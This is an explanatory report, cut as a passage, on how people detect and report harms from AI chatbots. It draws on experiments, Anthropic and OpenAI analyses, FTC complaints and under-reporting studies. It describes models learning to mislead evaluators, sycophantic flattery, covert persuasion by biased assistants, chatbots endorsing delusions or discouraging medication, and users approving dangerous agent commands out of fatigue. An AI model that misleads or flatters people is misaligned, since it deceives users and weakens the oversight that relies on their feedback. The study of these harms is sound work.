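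The experiment is much weaker evidence about the training method than about the evaluators. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The scoring model was not given the passages, so the model being trained had little chance to learn anything except how to make its answers sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-ratings version with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was learning to win approval for wrong answers.

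They did not repeat the human part of the study. Experienced readers accepted most of the wrong answers that came with the arguments, whatever made those arguments persuasive. Even before training, readers had accepted more than four in ten wrong answers.

A chatbot can also correct a user without the user realising it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement on a five-point scale, read a model's reply, and rated the statement again. Most of the ways models expressed disagreement did not reliably make clear to readers that the statement was inaccurate. A user who missed such a correction might act on a mistaken belief about a medicine. The company's log would contain the model's objection, but the user would not know there was anything to report.

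### Misjudging the effect on one's own opinions

A biased writing assistant can influence people without telling them anything false. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their text, based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

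In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount. Both effects were small by the usual standards, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22 and 0.19).

Few writers noticed the slant. Of those whose view the assistant supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. More than half of the second group still thought the suggestions were balanced. No group used a neutral assistant, so some writers might have called a neutral one biased too. The difference between the two groups suggests that complaints about bias would come largely from people who already disagreed with the output.

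Reports from even 10% of people would be more than enough to detect the slant. But the study asked participants directly, and a company that waited for unprompted reports would hear from far fewer. The company would also have to distinguish those reports from the complaints that any assistant receives.

Only 34% of the people the assistant agreed with, and about 20% of the others, thought it had changed their own argument, which is fewer than its effect on their writing might suggest. Many of those who denied being influenced may have been right, since a gap of ten percentage points means that the assistant changed the final answer of about one person in ten, on balance. But like the rejected women in the hiring example, no participant could tell whether she was one of the people affected.

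A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others makes the denials harder to believe. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so new information cannot explain the whole effect.

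The second experiment involved 1,097 people and covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Participants with a biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

If each affected person in the first experiment moved by one point, almost half of the group moved. Yet most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and many of them were probably wrong. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

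People also defer to AI when they can see that it disagrees with them. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers had made biased. They changed their answer on about 33% of trials when the system disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Their deference was understandable, since they had learned only that the system "was trained to perform the task". But people who assume that a disagreement is their own mistake will not report it as an error by the system.

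### Preferring the harmful answer

In the sycophancy experiments, participants could read the model's exact assessment of their behaviour, and they liked it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as a person in a quarrel from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged that person to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

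The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and the disapproving versions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

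Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a disapproving one.

Despite this, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the model more and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people described the sycophantic and the disapproving chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. If users of deployed chatbots respond the same way, they will give more thumbs-down ratings to candid advice than to flattery.

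The design leaves some doubt about who had made a mistake. The effects are largest for the imagined quarrels, where the only standard for who was wrong is a Reddit community's verdict. For the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so that experiment shows more clearly that the replies influenced people than that those people were wrong. There was also no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more contrite. Each participant saw only one version. Someone who could read both might recognize the flattery, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once it becomes visible.

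Persuaders arguing for a wrong answer were also more likely to succeed when they used flattery. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which compares human and AI persuaders, flattery was associated with 83% higher odds of success after controlling for other tactics. That is equivalent to a success rate of about 65% instead of 50%. This correlation may partly reflect persuaders flattering people who were already starting to agree. Outright false statements appeared in 51% of the AI conversations and 49% of the human ones, but had no clear link with success after controlling for other tactics.

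### What warnings, labels and training changed

Training helps people spot fake faces, though not by much. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled experiments that tried to improve detection and found an accuracy of 62.2%. That is about nine points above the average for images in Diel and colleagues' review, but the comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different studies. Stockner and colleagues advise caution about the practical value of the improvement. A systematic review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, describes the results of such attempts as mixed.

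Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warnings did not measurably reduce covert persuasion by a biased AI writing assistant. Some participants learned of the bias before writing and others right after, but neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who weren't told. A disclaimer like the one that tells ChatGPT users to check important information didn't reduce the assistant's influence either.

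These null results cannot rule out a small benefit from warnings, because the second experiment divided 1,097 people among several conditions. They also concern resistance to the bias rather than detection of it. A writer who knows about the bias could report it even while it was changing her mind, so a warning that produced more reports would help a complaint system even if it protected nobody at the time.

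Cheng and colleagues' second experiment comes close to testing the notice that Article 50 of the AI Act requires. All participants read AI-generated replies, but some believed that a person had written them. Those who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less, rated it lower and were less inclined to return, but their judgements of the quarrel shifted just as much as the other participants' did. This is a poor result for a rule that relies on disclosure to put users on their guard.

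Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared alongside the biased suggestion. To do that, the company would have to know which suggestions were biased, in which case it could remove them instead.

### When people did well

Participants in these studies caught many of the faults. Before the extra training, Wen and colleagues' programmers rejected 70% of the faulty programs, and even afterwards they rejected just over half. The readers easily caught self-contradictory arguments, such as one that began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Viewers catch most crude deepfakes. In each case, the user could find the fault in the output itself, without outside information.

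Having more time and more people also helps. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from panels of three to five people who judged each question without a time limit. The programs were checked against official tests, averaging 34 per problem, which people had written without hurrying. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote 2.4 tests per program. Because these panels and tests define the right answer, they can't be used to measure how accurate the groups were. But their use shows that the researchers trusted several unhurried people over one person working under a time limit. The sycophancy experiments likewise used a community's verdict as the standard for judging the chatbot's.

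Knowledge of the subject also matters. Somoray and colleagues list familiarity with the person shown among the factors that affect deepfake detection. In an extreme case, the woman whose face appears in a fake video can recognise it immediately if she sees it, because she knows where she was and what she did. Thousands of viewers who know nothing about her accept it as real. Similarly, the nurse who ignores a chatbot's dangerous dose has knowledge that most patients lack. Wen and colleagues did not test whether stronger specialists would have resisted the misleading answers, a gap they acknowledge.

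### Experiments last minutes, and use lasts months

Laboratory experiments probably overestimate how often people notice AI harm, because they ask participants to look for it. Participants who must label a face as real or fake are already suspicious, and those who must say whether an assistant was balanced have to think about whether it was. Ordinary users writing an email with a chatbot get no such prompt, and they are not paid for catching mistakes, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators were.

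In other ways, harm is harder to notice in the laboratory than in daily life. Jakesch and colleagues' task took about six minutes, including the survey. A real user can return to a doubtful answer the next day, ask a friend or look it up. Users also see what happens when they follow the advice. Someone who runs a faulty program will often see it crash, and someone who refuses to apologise after a quarrel may hear from the other person, who has not been talking to the chatbot.

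Repeated use could change these results in either direction, because people might learn a model's habits and discount them, or come to rely on it and stop checking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with further exposure. Cheng and colleagues chose minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants, and measured intentions more than behavior. The persuasion and sycophancy experiments also used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are less capable than newer systems.

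Researchers could not ethically reproduce the case of the man who spends months discussing his business idea with a sycophantic chatbot, because no review board would let them encourage someone to risk his savings to see when he noticed a problem. He would certainly notice the loss, but by then the cause might be spread over hundreds of conversations, each of which he had found helpful at the time.

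## Ratings and complaints from users of deployed chatbots

Chatbot companies hold records of the long, personal conversations that experimenters cannot ethically stage. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions:

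- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot confirms a false or unprovable belief, for example that the user's relatives and the intelligence services are conspiring against them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a romantic interest messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

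A flagged conversation is one that could do harm. The researchers could seldom confirm that it had done harm, because they saw only individual conversations and did not know the user's values or what happened to the user afterward.

One Claude model first removed conversations where the question was barely relevant, such as purely technical work. A stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as a match for "mild". The rates below, which come from Anthropic's summary of the study, are therefore rough.

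| Distortion potential | Moderate | Severe | Thumbs-up share if flagged | Thumbs-up share if the user seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk was also concentrated in certain topics, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

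The last two columns come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, flagged conversations had a larger share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations in general, so thumbs-down ratings are a poor way to find them. The pattern held across subject areas.

Approval ratings were well below average for conversations showing that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then expressed regret with comments like "it wasn't me". This is weaker evidence that users eventually catch the problem than it appears, because the classifier found these cases partly by looking for such regret. It would miss someone who regretted a message the next day but never reopened the conversation. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, and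 most expressed continued belief even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid answer. People who confide in a chatbot for hours may also rate it generously whatever it tells them. But in laboratory work by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies above disapproving ones, which makes the simpler explanation, that users liked the validation, more plausible.

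Flagged conversations became a larger share of the rated sample over the year, and the researchers could not establish why. Users may have sent fewer ratings about basic mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would have made all other feedback a larger share of the total.

The ratings also leave out the people whom users were talking about. When Claude distorted reality, it was most often about what a third person thought or felt. A husband whom Claude has diagnosed as a narcissist cannot rate the conversation and probably does not know it took place.

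### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings can also help cause a fault if a company trains its model on them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

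OpenAI trains its models partly to score well on several measures, known as reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the increase.

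Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs ratings, so the same kind of feedback that had helped to shape the model also helped to approve it. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model.

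The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Public complaints had accumulated in the meantime. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) treat these reports as essential to the rollback, because enough people posted about the same problem for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI's accounts are vaguer about why it rolled back the model. They mention "internal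 signals, including user feedback", and in the first, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up. The complaints very likely mattered, but an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would have acted as quickly without them.

Users exposed a fault that other users had approved, partly because they saw it in screenshots of other people's chats. A compliment to a stranger is much easier to find absurd than a compliment to oneself, which is what people judge when they rate an answer. The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. They couldn't have done this if ChatGPT had been equally sycophantic from its first day. Some people also tested the model on purpose, and Dai and colleagues describe posts in which users fed it monologues by unsavoury fictional characters to see what it would endorse.

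Dai and colleagues also point out that sycophancy was unusually easy to expose this way because it affected nearly everyone and produced examples funny or alarming enough to spread. Many serious faults, such as slightly worse medical advice for people who write in dialect, affect a small group of users and make dull posts. Even with GPT-4o, the users who believed what it told them were the least likely to post about it.

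### How few people rate an answer

Ratings are also scarce. The best figures come from a coding assistant that Google built for its own engineers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 of these engineers, covering about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. The engineers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). They might be expected to rate more often than the public does, since they used the tool fairly regularly and their own employer was developing it. But they were busy, and Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people's unwillingness to interrupt their work.

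Even if users rated only 2% of the 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential in Sharma and colleagues' calculation, the company would receive about 1,500 ratings a day. That would be enough for its staff to study, but the ratings lean towards approval.

Users reveal more in what they type than through rating buttons. When Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of the engineers' messages, it classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, roughly 13 times as many as the buttons had captured. But like the buttons, this method measures what users think of an answer, not whether it is right, so it can't distinguish an engineer who is happy with subtly broken code from one who is happy with working code.

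A lack of feedback is even harder to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper on training models from user conversations, reports that only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, because satisfied users often just end the conversation. Some users who have given up or failed to notice a mistake also leave without giving feedback.

The people who give feedback are probably not typical users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to learn who submits feedback and why. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men, although recruitment, partly through developer forums and a paid survey site, may account for some of that. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the feedback buttons favour quick, individual ratings of the model's performance. They give users no way to discuss problems with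 each other or raise concerns about what the system is used for.

Quick feedback can be valuable when users can recognise the fault. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, along with other labelled data, to make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than its predecessor. Users can look up a date they doubt, but they have much less reason to check a sycophantic answer.

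### Permission prompts

AI agents avoid the problem of scarce responses by stopping until the user answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, makes for permission to run a command or change a file.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure. To find out whether people were reading the commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with Solove's idea of consent fatigue.

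The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. The low stakes make it harder to explain the decline over a session, because they stayed the same throughout. The decline could be partly due to the fastest clickers being the most likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic also published these numbers to promote a product that replaces the prompts with an automated check, which did better than the testers by blocking 89% of the same commands.

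Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off Claude Code's permission prompts at some point or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts disabled. Yet when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they show that people will read a request that comes rarely and concerns something they care about.

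In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Neither the automated check nor review by the user involves asking the customers whose records an agent might delete.

### Public posts and complaints to the FTC

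People also describe bad experiences to each other. Zhang and others, in a 2025 study cited by Sharma and colleagues, examined excerpts of conversations with the companion app Replika that people had shared on Reddit, and identified six classes of harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Posts like these are useful for learning what kinds of harm exist, including kinds that no company thought to test for. They cannot show how common each kind is, because people choose which conversations to share, and those who are ashamed of a conversation or content with it may share nothing.

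Complaining to a government agency takes more effort than rating a response, and is much rarer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year when Gizmodo obtained them through a records request for *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. Even if only one in ten was American, the FTC received about one complaint for every 750,000 American users. In *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, FedScoop later counted a total of about 200 complaints against the major AI companies.

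Many complaints concern ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel, usage limits lower than advertised, and fake ChatGPT sites. A few describe physical harm from bad advice, including a sick puppy and burned skin. Others describe delusions. A user in Virginia did not sleep for more than 24 hours after ChatGPT's stories convinced them that assassins were after them. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She went to the FTC without first contacting OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for the company.

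The mother's complaint to the FTC is valuable because her son was in no position to make it himself. Most people who complained about their own delusions had come to doubt what the chatbot told them, at least in part. Those who still believe it see no reason to complain, so their cases will be missing from the FTC's files unless a relative notices.

The complaints are also hard to use as evidence. The FTC removed names before releasing them, so neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify the events. One complaint is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote some of it. Others are about cryptocurrency services that people had mistaken for Elon Musk's company xAI. A count of complaints about GPT-4o would also combine people who reported being harmed by the model with people who wanted it back. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT later in 2025,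 one user told the FTC that losing it had caused severe anxiety and that their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication.

An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses complaints to direct its investigations and spot trends. She did not say whether it was using them to investigate any AI service. In September 2026 the agency was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over potential risks to consumers.

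The FTC tries to estimate unreported losses from fraud, which people have complained about for much longer than chatbots. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion in 2025, according to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*. The agency estimates the true figure at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, or 4.5 to 40 times as much, depending on the method. Unreported harm from chatbots would be harder to estimate because users may not notice it, while fraud victims usually discover at some point that their money is gone.

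## Surveys and studies of how many harmed people report

Measuring under-reporting requires a count of harms that does not depend on complaints. Researchers can survey people about what happened to them, or follow a group closely and record every harm, which drug researchers call active surveillance. They then divide the number of reports by the number of harms to get the reporting rate. If researchers estimate from a survey that a fraud hit 20,000 people in a year, and the authorities received 1,000 complaints about it, the reporting rate is 5%.

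Both counts must cover the same kind of harm, and if they cover different numbers of people, researchers have to adjust for exposure. For example, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of side effects people reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number active surveillance found per 10,000 daily doses used.

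Surveys miss any harm that the victims didn't notice, so a reporting rate based on a survey covers only noticed harms. The share of all harms that people report is lower.

### Few AI surveys ask what people did next

Few surveys ask people both whether an AI system harmed them and what they did about it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults about how they use AI and what effect they expect it to have on society and on themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is more relevant because it asked 3,513 UK residents about online harms that AI may have generated, such as false information, fraud and deepfakes. About 67% had encountered at least one kind a few times. But coming across a false story is much less serious than losing money to one, and for each harm at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI was involved. The findings on these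 harms cover people's exposure and worry, but not whether they reported what they encountered.

In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 27.7% of participants with disabilities had experienced a healthcare denial in the past two years, compared with 10.8% of other participants. The foundation also asked whether participants suspected that AI had played a part. The difference in denial rates does not show that it did, and a patient may have no way to find out.

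For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. Eighty-two of them said somebody had made deepfake nudes of them. Of these 82, 48% blocked the person responsible, 35% reported the person to a platform where the images had appeared, and 21% went to the police. About 16% sought no support.

With only 82 victims in the survey, sampling error alone means the platform figure could be between about 25% and 45%. The survey also missed victims who did not know the images existed. The question was about platforms where the images were shared, so the developer of the tool that made them might have received no reports.

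Young people who had not experienced this harm expected to report it far more often. About 57% thought they would tell the platform, and 53% thought they would tell the police. A regulator that asked the public whether they would use a new complaint form could therefore greatly overestimate how many people would use it.

Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a later survey of 1,003 American minors, found that 87% of those who had experienced an online sexual interaction used an online tool afterwards. That figure combines blocking with reporting. A minor who only blocks the other person is protected from further contact but has not asked the company to review what happened.

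There are collections of reports of harm from chatbots, but no comparable rate. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group. Almost half came from relatives, friends or others close to the affected person. Clinicians found a loss of insight, meaning roughly that the person could not recognise their beliefs as a symptom, in about 60% of these second-hand accounts but only 22% of first-hand ones. People who lose insight may therefore not report for themselves, as the FTC complaints also suggested, but Morrin and colleagues point out that the difference may also arise because relatives write in about the more severe cases. Four of the second-hand accounts describe a death by suicide, and no survey of chatbot users could have reached those people.

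### Instagram's surveys of bad experiences

Social media companies have measured user reporting on a much larger scale. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's user safety work and later advised Instagram, gave a US Senate subcommittee results from Instagram's internal surveys (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). He testified that 51% of respondents had a negative experience on Instagram each week, 1% of those people reported the offending content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. For every 100,000 users, that means 51,000 had a bad experience, 510 reported it and about ten got the content removed.

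Those percentages are for users of all ages. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 21.8% said they had been the target of bullying in the past week. The researchers first estimated that 24.4% had received unwanted sexual advances, then revised the figure to 13%. The survey behind the 13% had 270,000 responses, according to *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, an article by the Japanese investigative newsroom Tansa. Sampling error can hardly explain such a large revision in a survey of that size, and a similar error in the 51% would change the reporting rate considerably.

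The 1% also depends on what counts as a bad experience. Among the young teenagers, 39.4% said they had compared themselves unfavourably with others, and it is not obvious which post they should report. Bejar adds that in his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no company rule. In half of the cases that teenagers called most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. The low removal rate therefore shows that many distressed people had nothing to gain from a system built to remove rule-breaking posts, but it doesn't show that moderators ignored 98% of valid complaints.

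Meta, Instagram's owner, published much more reassuring numbers. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites a company report that Meta acted on 97% of child endangerment content, and nearly 66% of bullying and harassment, before any user reported it. Such percentages cover only the content a company acted on. If Meta removed 100 bullying posts and its software found 66 of them first, the figure would be 66% whether users had seen 200 such posts or 20,000.

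### Fraud and drug side effects

Fraud is a better comparison for complaints to public authorities. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, victims complained to someone other than family and friends, mostly to a business involved in the transaction. Of all victims, 30% complained to the seller or manufacturer and about 12% to a bank or other payment service. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints.

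The overall reporting rate was stable across the three surveys but varied widely by type of fraud. About 20% of debt-relief victims complained to an agency or a Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product, so complaint counts understate weight-loss fraud far more than debt-relief fraud. Buyers may well blame themselves when diet pills fail, as Felstiner, Abel and Sarat would predict. The figures rely on victims' memories, and people may forget minor losses or complaints that produced no result.

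Drug safety researchers have the longest record of comparing how many harms are reported with how many occur. *Why are there deadly drugs?* recounts a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared voluntary reports with the adverse drug reactions found by monitoring in hospitals and general practices, and a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

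Even severe reactions can go unreported. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, describes a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme. Two Australian studies found much higher rates. Doctors or other staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients at one centre, and 47.5% of anaphylactic reactions to certain drugs among 80 patients. The studies were small, but they show that a well-organised hospital can report far more than the 6% implied by the median.

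Trained staff also fail to recognise reactions. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals, 38% of whom admitted that they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Of the 55 who had never reported one, 78% said they would have if they had come across a suspected case. Some may have seen no reactions, but it seems unlikely that most of them had seen none.

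### Who reports less

If a neighbourhood makes few complaints, it may have few problems or residents who seldom complain. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two using 223,416 requests to New York City about street trees. The first call about a fallen tree establishes that it has fallen. Further calls about the same tree, until an inspector arrives or a set period ends, show how readily people in the area report:

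reporting rate = later calls / total days observed

Suppose that people make ten more calls about ten fallen trees over a combined 50 days after the first call about each tree. The rate is 0.2 calls per tree per day, so a newly fallen tree would go an average of 1 / 0.2 = 5 days before its first call.

Liu and colleagues estimate that a hazardous tree in poor condition goes unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Differences between neighbourhoods were larger, and residents of some reported problems three times as fast as residents of others. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported similar problems faster. In Chicago the gaps between neighbourhoods were also large, but some of the demographic patterns differed.

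This method needs several independent witnesses to one event, but most chatbot conversations have only one. Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) sets out other conditions under which reports can reveal true rates of harm. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* instead uses nine law enforcement cases to compare information on each company's victims with the complaints about that company, which shows whether a group that filed few complaints was harmed anyway.

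The fraud surveys also found that better-educated victims complained more. Latino victims complained less than others, although Anderson found no statistically significant difference by age or across racial and ethnic groups overall. Children may be the group least likely to report harm themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and all of the accounts came from third parties such as journalists, litigants or regulators.

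### Why people stop reporting

*Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, 2024) describes interviews with 22 social media users who had recently flagged posts. They blocked accounts to protect themselves, but flagged posts mainly to protect other people, and hoped that others would do the same for them. This partly answers the economic objection that people who report have too little to gain. But their willingness to flag depends on platforms responding. Some platforms sent only a thank-you message, and some participants decided that flagging was a "smokescreen" and stopped. Others objected to treating unpaid work as an obligation, or feared attacks from the person they reported if flags became public. Everyone in the study had flagged something, so the interviews cannot explain why most people never flag posts.

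Victims of abuse have further reasons not to report it. Thorn found that fear of shame and judgement increasingly kept minors from seeking help. In *Tools for Reporting Online Violence Are Broken. Here's How to Fix Them*, Hakimi (2025) argues that reporting forces people to relive the abuse, usually without any resolution, and that someone harassed on several platforms must start again on each. Hakimi runs a service that helps people report, so she has a vested interest in this argument. She cites a survey of about 150 people with experience of online abuse, in which one in three victims reported the abuse to moderators and one in four would never tell anybody.

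Better design can keep people from abandoning a report. While Bejar was at Facebook, his team rewrote its reporting questions in language it had tested with teenagers. The new form also asked how they felt and offered help suited to their answers. Among 13- and 14-year-olds who opened the form, the share who completed it rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new version had more steps. These figures don't show how many harmed teenagers opened the form.

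### Which rates apply to AI

| Harm and source | Who received the report | Share reported | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad experience on Instagram (Bejar) | The platform | 1% | An upsetting chatbot answer |
| Deepfake nudes (Thorn) | The platform where they appeared | 35% | The same harm |
| Fraud (Anderson) | Seller or manufacturer | 30% | A costly mistake, reported to the AI company |
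| Fraud (Anderson) | Government or Better Business Bureau | 4.8% | The same mistake, reported to a regulator |
| Drug reactions (Hazell and Shakir) | Drug safety system | 6% | A faulty diagnostic tool, reported by a hospital |

Only the deepfake figure measures an AI harm directly. The fraud rates are a reasonable guide to how often users report a chatbot that they know cost them money, but they are probably too high, because fraud victims can often hope for a refund. Anderson found that less than 1% of victims complained to a state or federal authority. At that rate, the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received in about a year would represent more than 9,300 people. But many of those complaints were about subscriptions and similar matters, and the estimate leaves out everyone who never noticed a problem.

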